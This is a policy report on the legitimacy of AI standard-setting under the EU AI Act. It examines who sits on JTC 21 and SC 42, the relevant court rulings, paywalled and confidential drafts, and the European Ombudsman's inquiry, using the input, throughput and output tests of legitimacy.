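# The legitimacy of AI technical standard-setting: input, throughput and output

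## The three tests of legitimacy and the bodies that write AI standards

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a cable or managing the risks of software. Committees of experts write standards, mostly within private associations, and companies are in principle free to ignore them. Three bodies do much of this work for artificial intelligence. SC 42 belongs to the international organisations ISO and IEC, JTC 21 belongs to the European organisations CEN and CENELEC, and NIST is an agency of the US government. JTC 21's position is unusual because the European Union's AI Act of 2024 states its duties in broad terms and gives legal effect to certain standards that fill in the detail. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the real rule-making under the Act would happen in standardisation.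 The question of legitimacy is whether such a committee has any right to make these rules.

### Legitimacy, legality and acceptance

Legitimacy is the right to make rules that other people have reason to accept. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) defines a legitimating argument as one that establishes a moral duty to obey a collective decision, even when the decision goes against what a person wants.

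Legality is narrower than legitimacy. A rule-maker acts legally if the law gives it the power to make rules and it uses that power in the proper form. A standards committee can act legally without giving anyone outside the committee a reason to defer to it.

Acceptance is a fact about what people believe or do. Volpato and Eliantonio (2024) point out in *The participation of civil society in ETSI* that in the tradition of Max Weber, legitimacy is the belief of the ruled that a rule is valid, whereas a normative conception measures power against standards it ought to meet. They quote a theory of acceptance from Temple, another contributor to the same journal issue, who holds that in a competitive market, the market determines whether a standard is legitimate. Every manufacturer may adopt a standard because customers ask for it, but a job applicant turned down by a screening system took no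 part in that choice and has probably never heard of the standard.

### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf derives two kinds of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase "government of the people, by the people, for the people". Input legitimacy, from "by the people", means that binding decisions should come from the authentic preferences of those they bind, so that people obey rules they have in some sense made themselves. Output legitimacy, from "for the people", means that decisions should serve the common interest and solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. For Scharpf, output legitimacy also means that government must protect minorities and individuals from abuse and stop office holders and their clienteles from using public power for themselves. A standard that brought products to market quickly but left people exposed to discrimination would therefore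 also fail on output.

Input and output legitimacy can be at odds. Scharpf considers decisions made by consensus highly legitimate on the input side, because people who have agreed to a rule have little reason to complain about it. But he warns that when interests conflict, seeking consensus may prevent any effective solution. Standards bodies work by consensus, so this warning applies to them.

In *Governing in Europe*, Scharpf (1999) applied the distinction to the EU. He argued that legal and economic integration makes national governments less able to solve problems, which weakens their democratic legitimacy. He concluded that the EU itself has to rely on output for its legitimacy, because it lacks both a government that voters choose directly and the strong common identity that majority rule needs.

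In 2013 the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added a third test to these two. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, she argued that theorists had overlooked what happens between a political system's inputs and its outputs. She called the quality of this process throughput legitimacy and divided it into five parts. Efficacy concerns whether the decision-making process works and has adequate rules; too many vetoes weaken it. Accountability means that decision-makers answer for their decisions, which requires a specific forum to question them, as the European Parliament questions Commissioners. Transparency means that decisions are public and citizens have access to information about the process. Accountability depends on transparency but cannot be replaced by it, since a committee may publish minutes that nobody with power over it will read.

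The remaining parts, inclusiveness and openness, both concern organised groups' access. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) later separated them, defining openness as outside groups' opportunity to get involved and inclusiveness as the breadth and balance of the groups that do. They set efficacy aside as mainly technical and kept the other four parts.

Schmidt's best-known claim is that good results can offset weak participation and strong participation can offset mediocre results, but good procedure can't make up for a lack of either. A corrupt, incompetent or biased procedure, however, damages both participation and results. One of her examples is the Santer Commission, the EU executive of the late 1990s, whose nepotism and abusive contracts obscured its successful negotiations on the euro and on enlargement.

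Examples like this are about public perception, and they apply poorly to a committee that hardly any citizen has heard of. A biased procedure in such a committee may not reduce public trust at all and still be a good reason not to defer to the committee. Volpato and Eliantonio hold that the three kinds of legitimacy reinforce one another rather than trade off, and they expect a more inclusive and transparent process to produce standards that respond better to society's needs. That is plausible, but they assume it and do not test it.

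In *The limits of proceduralism*, Jens Steffek (2019) objects that throughput is a tailor-made yardstick for technocratic bodies that no majority controls, and so is open to "apologetic uses". Such a body can point to its consultations and rulebook and ignore the question of who gave it power. Schmidt and Wood reply that they never meant throughput to stand alone, and that it complements input and output without replacing either. Their reply defends the theory but does less to prevent bodies from using throughput this way in practice. Standards organisations are an obvious place to look for this problem, since they advertise their openness and consensus.

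Steffek also complains that the borders of throughput are fuzzy. Schmidt, for example, counts pressure groups as input when they campaign to sway elected representatives, and as throughput when they take part in the consultations through which officials make policy. Volpato and Eliantonio follow her in their study of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and place civil society participation under throughput. This division suits standard-setting poorly. Nobody elects a technical committee, so its membership is the nearest thing it has to representation, and counting membership as throughput would leave almost nothing under input. This report draws a simpler line, counting who takes part as input and how the work is conducted as throughput. Schmidt's claim that good throughput offsets nothing therefore no longer automatically covers participation.

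### Who owns the committees and who votes

ISO and IEC are private associations based in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country, some of them private and others arms of government. The two organisations set up SC 42 in 2017 as the AI subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology. Each country, whatever its size, has one vote there, cast by its national body. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

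CEN and CENELEC are also private associations. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including several outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Turkey. They established JTC 21 in June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society apply through their national standards body, according to the European Commission's published answers on AI Act standards. The experts write the text and the national bodies vote on it, with Germany's vote weighted more heavily than Malta's. The Annex III organisations, four EU-funded bodies that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers, may attend and comment but cannot vote. Commission officials attend meetings as "European Counsellors" but take no part in the drafting.

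This national principle sets CEN and CENELEC apart from ETSI, which companies join directly. The Commission complained that ETSI's rules gave some corporate interests uneven voting power. Volpato and Eliantonio describe how the EU then amended its standardisation regulation in December 2022 to reserve certain decisions on European standards for the national standards bodies in all three organisations.

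NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It has no members and does not put its guidance to a vote. Its staff draft the guidance and invite public comment, and the agency decides what to publish. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and was published in January 2023, two years after Congress called for it.

JTC 21 can draw on SC 42's work. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, and a parallel agreement between CENELEC and IEC, a European standard can refer to an international one or adopt its full text if the European members approve. A document that the American and Chinese standards bodies have voted on can therefore become a European standard. Scharpf worried about a similar mismatch between the people who make decisions and the people affected by them, though he was concerned with national economic policies.

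The EU prefers international standards where they fit its law, but in AI they have not always fit. SC 42's standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps organisations set up a management system for AI. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286, which became the first AI standard to complete the whole European standardisation process.

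### From essential requirements to presumption of conformity

The process begins with the AI Act, in which the European Parliament and the member states' governments set essential requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The requirements are broadly worded. For example, a provider must make its system accurate to an "appropriate" level, but the Act gives no figure.

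The Commission then sends the European standards organisations a formal request that lists the subjects it wants standards on and ties them to provisions of the law. The AI request has ten subjects. Most follow the essential requirements, and two cover quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system complies.

JTC 21 then drafts the text. When it is ready, CEN and CENELEC put it out to public enquiry, in which each national standards body gathers comments in its own country and submits them with its position. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, reached this stage in May 2026. After the committee has dealt with the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote. The catalogue entry for EN 18286, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that its vote closed on 11 June 2026. Members must then publish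 an approved European standard unchanged as a national standard, even if they voted against it.

EN 18286 was published in July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17, the Act's provision on quality management. At that point the standard still had no legal effect under the Act. The Commission first has to assess whether a standard accurately reflects the law, using an annex that maps the standard's clauses to the legal requirements. If satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. It did so for EN 18286 through an implementing decision that took effect on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

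Citation in the Official Journal triggers the last step, the presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a provider who follows the cited standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. The presumption applies only to those requirements. The European Commission's request describes it as extending to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Oddly, the first standard to advance concerns Article 17, which is outside that range.

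In October 2026 the Commission proposed rules that would cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use common specifications (technical rules that it adopts itself) and let other standards organisations contribute.

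### Why a voluntary standard is hard to avoid

Providers do not have to use harmonised standards, but one that doesn't must work out what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means, document its reasoning and persuade an authority that may disagree. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law, though authorities can rebut that presumption. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission called manufacturers who rely on cited standards "automatically deemed compliant", which overstates the presumption but conveys how valuable it is. The AI Act gives providers of biometric systems a further incentive, because they may assess their own systems only if they apply the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, they must bring in an outside assessor.

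Buyers and insurers can also press firms to follow a standard by asking for it by name. Volpato and Eliantonio argue on these grounds that formally voluntary standards still need legitimacy. They point to the public-law effects of harmonised standards, and to earlier research in which whether firms felt bound by a standard had little to do with its formal legal status.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered the legal status of harmonised standards in 2016, in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14). An Irish builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin, pyrite in the rock swelled, and the building cracked. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock, given that a private body had written it. The Court held that it could. A harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published forms part of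 EU law, because its contents determine whether a product enjoys the presumption of conformity. The judges relied heavily on the Commission's role in starting, managing and monitoring the work and in publishing the reference. In their view, the standard had legal effects even though a manufacturer might prove compliance by other means.

The ruling did not make the standard compulsory. The Court added that the presumption did not bind Irish judges who had to decide, under national sales law, whether the rock was of merchantable quality. But the ruling treated cited standards as public rather than private, and the Court built on it in 2024 when it ruled on public access to standards in *Public.Resource.Org*.

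## Input legitimacy: who delegates the power and who takes part

JTC 21 can trace its authority back to voters. Citizens elect the European Parliament and the national governments that together passed the AI Act, the Act relies on harmonised standards, and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them. Critics accept that this chain exists, but they object that it leaves too much of the real decision to JTC 21, a committee that voters cannot hold to account and where companies have many of the seats.

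### Why broad duties shift power to a committee

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) makes the best-known version of this criticism, based on the Commission's original proposal. It starts from the broad wording of the essential requirements. Article 9, for example, requires providers to reduce risk until what remains is "acceptable", but does not define that level. Because following a standard is cheaper and safer than interpreting such a duty alone, the standards will contain the rules that providers follow in practice.

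Those rules involve value judgements. Even writing a safety standard for toys means deciding how much risk is tolerable when the evidence is uncertain. The AI Act extends the use of harmonised standards to privacy, non-discrimination and other fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) write in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that such standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights.

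Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that consumer groups with little money struggle to take part in standardisation. Most of the communities that AI systems affect have no experience of it, and may have no organisation to speak for them in Brussels. Gornet and Maxwell add that the standards bodies lack expertise in fundamental rights. Parliament cannot easily step in, because it has no binding veto. Like a member state, it can lodge a formal objection to a standard, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

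JTC 21 has some authority because Parliament voted for a law that left many terms open, knowing who would define them, and legislatures routinely delegate detail. How much authority it has depends on whether legislators kept a way to correct the result and whether they delegated only details or larger decisions too.

### What the final Act changed

Article 40 of the final Act requires participants in standardisation to ensure a balanced representation of interests and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders. This adds less than it seems to, because the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation already required the standards organisations to encourage and facilitate such participation. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were considering that earlier duty when they doubted that existing efforts would be enough. Article 40 sets no quotas and gives no affected group a vote.

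Article 41 is a stronger but still partial answer to the complaint about private rule-making, because it allows a public institution to take over. The Commission may adopt common specifications if, among other grounds, the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights concerns. But the 2021 proposal already contained a version of this power, and the Commission has been reluctant to use it. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Parliament would have no vote on common specifications either, so Article 41 does little to reduce the distance from elected representatives.

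### The Meroni limit on delegation

EU law also restricts how much power an institution may delegate. The rule comes from a 1958 case in which Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payments into a scrap metal scheme. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had left private-law bodies to run the scheme. The Court of Justice annulled the demand and held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can review strictly against objective criteria. The court ruled out delegating wide discretion because the delegate's choices would then replace the institution's, and responsibility would pass to a body that the treaties never empowered.

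Working out how to test a cable to a given level of safety looks like an executive task, but deciding how much discrimination to tolerate in a hiring system seems to involve discretion. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius see a problem here for the whole system of harmonised standards, which assumes that the bodies writing them are private and outside judicial scrutiny. The more the courts treat the standards as law, as the Court of Justice did in *James Elliott Construction*, the more the system resembles the delegation of discretion that *Meroni* forbids.

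The Commission argues in its defence that it never delegates the decision. It writes the request, monitors the drafting, reviews the result and can refuse citation. Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the Court, took a similar view in *Public.Resource.Org*. According to Gornet and Maxwell, she regarded the Commission as the institution that adopts harmonised standards and the standards organisations as preparatory bodies.

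This defence works only if the Commission controls the contested choices. In the same reply to the Ombudsman, it maintained that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content so long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the legal requirements. A measure of fairness could be classed as technical content or as a matter of legal requirements. If officials treat it as technical content, no public body has chosen it. Moreover, by refusing citation the Commission can only block a bad choice, not replace it with a better one.

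### A value choice inside Article 10

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and to take steps against it. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, note that the Act leaves much of the detail to standards bodies, including how to assess bias.

Suppose a hiring system screens two groups of 100 applicants each. Half of group A is qualified for the job, but only a fifth of group B is. The system accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

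| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified but accepted | 5 | 8 |
| Total accepted | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The system treats the groups equally in its error rates, because group membership doesn't change the chance of acceptance for qualified applicants or for unqualified ones. But its selection rates are unequal, since it accepts 45 people from group A and 24 from group B. Its precision, the share of accepted people who are qualified, is also unequal. One in three of those accepted from group B is unqualified, compared with one in nine from group A.

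Better engineering can remove this conflict only if it stops the system from accepting any unqualified people. If *q* is the qualified share of a group, *t* the rate at which the system accepts qualified people and *f* the rate at which it accepts unqualified people, then precision is *tq* / (*tq* + *f*(1 − *q*)). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, precision is lower in the group with the smaller *q*, unless *f* is zero.

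A standard that names one measure of fairness determines who loses out, because equalising a different measure would disadvantage different people. To reach 89% precision in group B while still accepting 16 qualified people, the system could accept only two unqualified applicants instead of eight. An unqualified applicant would then have a 2.5% chance of being accepted in group B and a 10% chance in group A. To select 45 people from each group, the system would have to accept at least 25 unqualified applicants from group B. To select 24 from each, it would have to turn away at least 26 qualified applicants from group A.

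Gornet and Maxwell describe a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, American software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. It penalised African Americans by one measure of fairness but was fair by another. They conclude that a standard may define the available measures and how to calculate them, but that regulators and judges should decide which one applies and how much unfairness is tolerable.

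That would spare JTC 21 the value choice, but companies might end up making it instead. Gornet and Maxwell themselves expect manufacturers to display whichever measure makes their system look unbiased. *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, Veale's note on the 2021 proposal, considers a similar question about how uncertain a system may be before it has to warn its user. He argues that if standards bodies leave such matters to providers, they are not really setting a standard.

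Veale also warns that bias is only the most visible part of the problem, not its core. Under Article 9, a standard has to settle whether risks to communities count or only risks to individuals. Under Article 12, it affects how much data a system logs, and more logging helps investigators but also means more data collection. Under Article 15, it may or may not penalise a system that performs badly on some groups. Even the word "qualified" in the example above contains a hidden assumption. Veale observes that developers who use school grades as data assume that grades reflect achievement, which is not always true.

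By July 2025 JTC 21 had approved two documents on data quality and bias, neither of them a full standard, and Davis and Schmidt found that both avoided the question of what bias is. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, sees a wider pattern of standards organisations acting cautiously and keeping their texts general. General texts let the committee avoid an argument about its right to decide what bias is, and leave that decision to the provider.

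### Counting the members of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people involved in JTC 21 and found 143 for *Bias baked in* (January 2025). Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Academia and think tanks accounted for 16% and civil society for 9%. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

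The European Commission did not dispute the general picture. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written that same month, it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It also mentioned more than 200 registered experts but admitted that it had no official figures, so its statement about industry is an impression rather than a second count.

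A year later, the Commission gave a different account in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission still held no official statistics.

New members may explain part of the change, but the two counts could differ even if the committee had stayed the same. Estimates of its size differ. The political scientists Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, cite over 1,000 experts, five times the number the Commission gave. A register includes people who rarely attend, and a questionnaire covers only those who answer it. People who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to answer a questionnaire on the subject. LinkedIn may skew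 the count in the opposite direction, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect such a bias, but it could not test for one.

Estimates of the corporate share of JTC 21 depend most on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies because they need not publicly declare whose interests they are paid to represent. On a questionnaire, a self-employed consultant might reasonably tick "independent". If all 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample had done so, the corporate share would have fallen from 55% to 38%. Companies are probably the largest group in JTC 21, but whether business has a majority depends on who the consultants' clients are, and no public record shows that.

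### Why seats do not equal influence

The national standards bodies hold the votes, and each forms its position in a national "mirror committee", so counting experts would show little anyway. Corporate Europe Observatory examined the few committees that publish their membership. Industry held more than half of the places on the French committee, and civil society held 4%. On the British committee, two of 89 members came from civil society. On the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 came from industry.

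A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, while a small firm or a charity usually joins one. An unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced much the same opinion in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position agreed at home. Large firms can also offer their internal policies as a first draft. Gornet, who interviewed JTC 21 experts for her thesis, found that those from large companies tend to work in teams, whereas academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money.

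Much of this evidence comes from anonymous participants speaking to a group that campaigns on corporate power, and some of it suggests that corporate influence has limits. The group says large American firms pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 instead of writing what became EN 18286. The dispute took up more than a year, but the companies did not get what they wanted. Civil society experts also told the group that they were making a difference in the working groups, where arguments matter more than votes.

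### The Annex III organisations

The EU tries to correct the imbalance through the four Annex III organisations, all of which follow the work of JTC 21. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman describes what they do:

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | Average EU grants per year, all standards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million (action grants) |
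| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million (operating grants) |
| ECOS | The environment | Seems to monitor the work without joining technical discussions | €833,000 (operating grants) |
| ETUC | Workers | Leads the task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 (operating grants) |

The grants come to about €4.2 million a year for all of European standardisation, of which AI is a small part. The Commission considers that they offset most of the organisations' costs, but concedes that long projects, the expense of taking part and a shortage of standardisation skills still hold the organisations back. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months. The Annex III organisations have no vote when the drafting ends. SBS, which holds the most powerful post of the four, represents small businesses.

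The four categories date from the 2012 regulation, which mentions health, safety and the environment but not fundamental rights. None of the categories covers people whom an AI system assesses when they apply for welfare or cross a border. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which works on children's rights, take part in JTC 21 without Annex III status.

The Commission's October 2026 proposal would repeal the 2012 regulation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The Commission says the proposal would widen participation for smaller firms. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small firms' representatives (SBS and two business federations) welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation.

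### Participation in SC 42

Civil society has less say in SC 42. National bodies vote there too, but the committee's 51 participating members in late 2025 included those of the United States, China and Russia. No European law guarantees anyone else a place. Outside organisations must apply for liaison status, which lets them contribute but not vote, and the committee's national members decide on each application. Hennessy and Mügge report that some ISO and IEC committees have turned down ECOS, ETUC and SBS. The Commission itself has liaison status in SC 42.

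Reliable figures on who takes part in standard-setting are scarce. Corporate Europe Observatory had to rely on a 2004 study of ISO, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations made up 3%. The Observatory also found that a Huawei vice president chaired SC 42 and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups.

This matters in Europe because JTC 21 borrows from SC 42. Hennessy and Mügge count about 20 of SC 42's 82 published or planned standards that overlap with the European work programme and contribute to harmonised standards. A trade union with a seat in JTC 21 may therefore first see a text after companies have already negotiated it in SC 42.

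### Industry's expertise and the Commission's influence

The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning legal duties into specifications takes people who know how AI systems are built, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

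Expertise is a good reason to include engineers from industry on standards committees. They know which tests are feasible and what a requirement would cost, and a committee without them might write standards that nobody could follow. But knowing how to measure two kinds of error gives an engineer no special authority to say which kind matters more. The argument from expertise also concerns the quality of the standard, which is a matter of output legitimacy, and doesn't show that people who had no part in writing the standard consented to it.

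A different defence is that public officials have more say than the formal arrangement suggests. Hennessy and Mügge studied more than fifty official documents, interviewed ten people off the record, and found that the Commission has gone beyond its formal role and been exceptionally involved in AI standards. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and it plans to assess the finished standards itself, which it ordinarily leaves to outside consultants. Participants also described officials intervening when drafts departed from the AI Act, but Hennessy and Mügge treat this claim with caution because it rests on few sources and the meetings are confidential.

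If Hennessy and Mügge are right, the Commission has not simply surrendered its power to private bodies. The Commission answers to Parliament, which can dismiss it, so its influence over the standards gives them a somewhat stronger link to voters. This is still a weak form of authorisation, because Parliament gains no further say over the text when officials steer a draft in a closed meeting, and the Commission still describes the content as the standards organisations' responsibility. Hennessy and Mügge add that heavy intervention may damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation, which depends on participants believing that their consensus decides the outcome.

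## Throughput legitimacy: secrecy, paywalls and oversight of the procedure

Hennessy and Mügge could say little for certain about how Commission officials steer JTC 21's drafts, because the committee meets in private. This privacy makes the procedure hard to judge. The information people need depends on their purpose. A company that wants to comply needs the finished standard. A critic who wants to know why the committee dropped a clause needs the drafts and minutes, and one who suspects that a single industry wrote a clause needs the names and employers of the people in the room. The Court of Justice has opened access only to finished standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal.

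### Who owns a standard and who pays for it

CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write European standards. The European Commission explained in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman that the experts assign the right to exploit their contributions to the two organisations, for the benefit of the national standards bodies. The national bodies sell the finished text in their own shops. The income helps pay for the secretariats that organise committees, and the national bodies pay membership fees to CEN and CENELEC.

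ISO and IEC work in much the same way. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act, is about fifty pages long and has sold for roughly 200 Swiss francs in ISO's online shop. A large AI provider will hardly notice the price, but it matters more to a small firm that needs a whole set of standards, or to a charity that wants to check a single clause. The total cost can also grow, because applying one standard often requires others that it refers to.

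### The Public.Resource.Org case

In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org in California and Right to Know in Ireland, challenged this arrangement by asking the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards from CEN. Three covered the safety of toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth covered a test for nickel released from coated objects. A 2001 EU regulation gives the public a right to documents that the institutions hold, even if somebody else wrote them. But an institution must refuse if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission refused, citing CEN's copyright.

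The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the refusal in July 2021. It accepted that the Commission had good grounds to treat the standards as copyright works and that giving them away would hurt CEN commercially. It also held that the public interest in a working standardisation system outweighed free access to the texts.

On appeal, Advocate General Medina advised the Court of Justice in June 2023 to overturn that judgment. She reasoned that EU legislation can't operate properly without harmonised standards, so they are part of the law and should not, in principle, have copyright protection. Even if they did, she thought free access to the law should take precedence over copyright.

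The Court of Justice ruled for the two organisations on 5 March 2024 but took a narrower route. It relied on its earlier finding in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law. It reasoned that the rule of law requires everyone to have free access to EU law, so that people can find out their rights and duties. People whom a law protects must also be able to check whether those bound by it comply. The Court noted that the EU's chemicals regulation made the nickel test mandatory for manufacturers. It concluded that an overriding public interest justified disclosing all four standards, and annulled the refusal.

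The point about checking compliance is the most important one for AI. Providers can afford to buy the standards, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring system may want to know what the provider was supposed to test and has no commercial reason to buy them.

Because the Court found an overriding public interest, it did not need to decide whether a harmonised standard can have copyright at all, so someone who obtains a copy from the Commission can read it but can't assume a right to republish it. The Court also did not order anyone to put standards online for free, and the case did not concern drafts.

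Public.Resource.Org has had more success on copyright in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in 2023 that it could post standards online for non-commercial purposes once the government had incorporated them into law. NIST's guidance avoids the problem because American copyright law does not cover the work of federal employees. NIST also published drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework and the comments it received on them. But that framework is voluntary and creates no presumption of conformity, so secrecy would have done less harm there than in JTC 21.

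### Access since the ruling

The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards once it has cited them. This duty began to apply to EN 18286 when the Commission cited it in October 2026. The standard had been on sale since July, so for about three months companies could buy the text while the ruling gave the public no right to it.

Disclosure on request is slower than publication. A reader has to know which standard to ask for, and the 2001 regulation gives the Commission fifteen working days to answer, with an extension in some cases. The ruling also leaves it unclear whether access extends to documents that a cited standard refers to. If EN 18286 refers to an international standard that the Commission has not cited, the reader may have to buy that standard.

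ISO and IEC went to the General Court in late 2024 to challenge the Commission's decision to release harmonised standards that contain their texts. The dispute matters for JTC 21 because it borrows from SC 42. If adoption in Europe means that anyone can read a standard without paying, ISO and IEC have a reason to share their texts less freely. Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, says the problems behind the Commission's October 2026 proposal include access to harmonised standards and the effect on the use of international ones. The proposal includes new rules on transparency and the accessibility of standards, but Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

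The standards bodies' main argument is that if people can read standards for free, fewer will buy them, and national bodies will have less to spend on the committees that write them. In their response to the EU's Single Market Strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) embraced "free readability" of harmonised standards while insisting on copyright. The term suggests a compromise in which anyone may read a standard but the national bodies keep the exclusive right to sell copies.

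Such a compromise would probably save some of the income. An engineering team that has to search a standard, annotate it and share it within the company may well pay for a licensed copy even if the text is free to read on a screen. It is uncertain how many would pay, and the national bodies have reason to worry. But a shortfall would justify finding the money elsewhere rather than charging people to read rules with legal effect. The EU already gives grants to the European standards organisations and could give more. CEN and CENELEC would then depend more on the Commission, however, and their independence is part of their case for writing standards.

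### Drafts, minutes and names

A person outside the committee sees very little of a standard before it is finished.

| Material | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Anyone who asks the Commission or buys a copy |
| Published standard not yet cited | Buyers |
| Draft at public enquiry | Interested parties, through a national standards body |
| Earlier drafts, agendas and minutes | Participants and a few Commission officials |
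| Experts' employers and clients | Not listed, even on the committee's internal platform |

CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations state that working documents should not go to anyone outside the bodies taking part in the work. Under a code of conduct that the chair presents at the start of each meeting, participants who use information from the meeting may not reveal who else was there or whom those people work for, unless the official minutes contain that information or the person concerned agrees. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the minutes stay within the committee because of data protection and copyright.

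Some of this secrecy can be defended. An engineer may be more willing to admit that a test favours her employer's product if the remark won't appear in the press, and committees that work by consensus need people to change their minds. These reasons justify keeping individual remarks confidential, but not the committee's membership, since a list of members and employers would reveal nothing about the discussion. Data protection law is a more serious obstacle to publishing such a list, but the committee could ask experts to consent to publication when they join.

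In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory used the 2001 regulation to ask the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the risk and quality management standards. The Commission replied in August that the department in charge did not receive agendas and minutes directly and had no access to documents showing the experts' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory did not use its right to ask for a review.

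The Commission told the Ombudsman that five officials in its AI Office and a few colleagues elsewhere can log in to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform. Its officials also attend working group meetings. By its account, the Commission can read the committee's papers but does not "hold" them, so the public has no right to request them. The Commission also cited a questionnaire as evidence that companies do not make up most of JTC 21, but the results are on the same platform, where outsiders can't check them.

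CEN and CENELEC point out in an annex to the Commission's reply that they have done more than is customary to inform the public about AI. JTC 21 has its own website and a LinkedIn group, and its task group on inclusiveness helps to produce a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter is useful for following the timetable and learning how to join, but less useful for finding out what the drafts contain. The December issue, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers with detailed questions to their national standards body.

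Public enquiry is a more substantial concession, because outsiders can read the draft and comment on it. But it comes late, after the committee has settled the structure and most of the wording. Outsiders still have no right to see earlier drafts, even if they want to know why one contained a stricter test.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

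She first asked how the Commission understood its own responsibility. In its January 2025 answer to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) had denied responsibility for the content of standards "or the way in which they produce it". That was hard to reconcile with *James Elliott Construction*, in which the Court relied on the Commission's close supervision. In February 2026, however, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail, though it still left drafting to the standards bodies.

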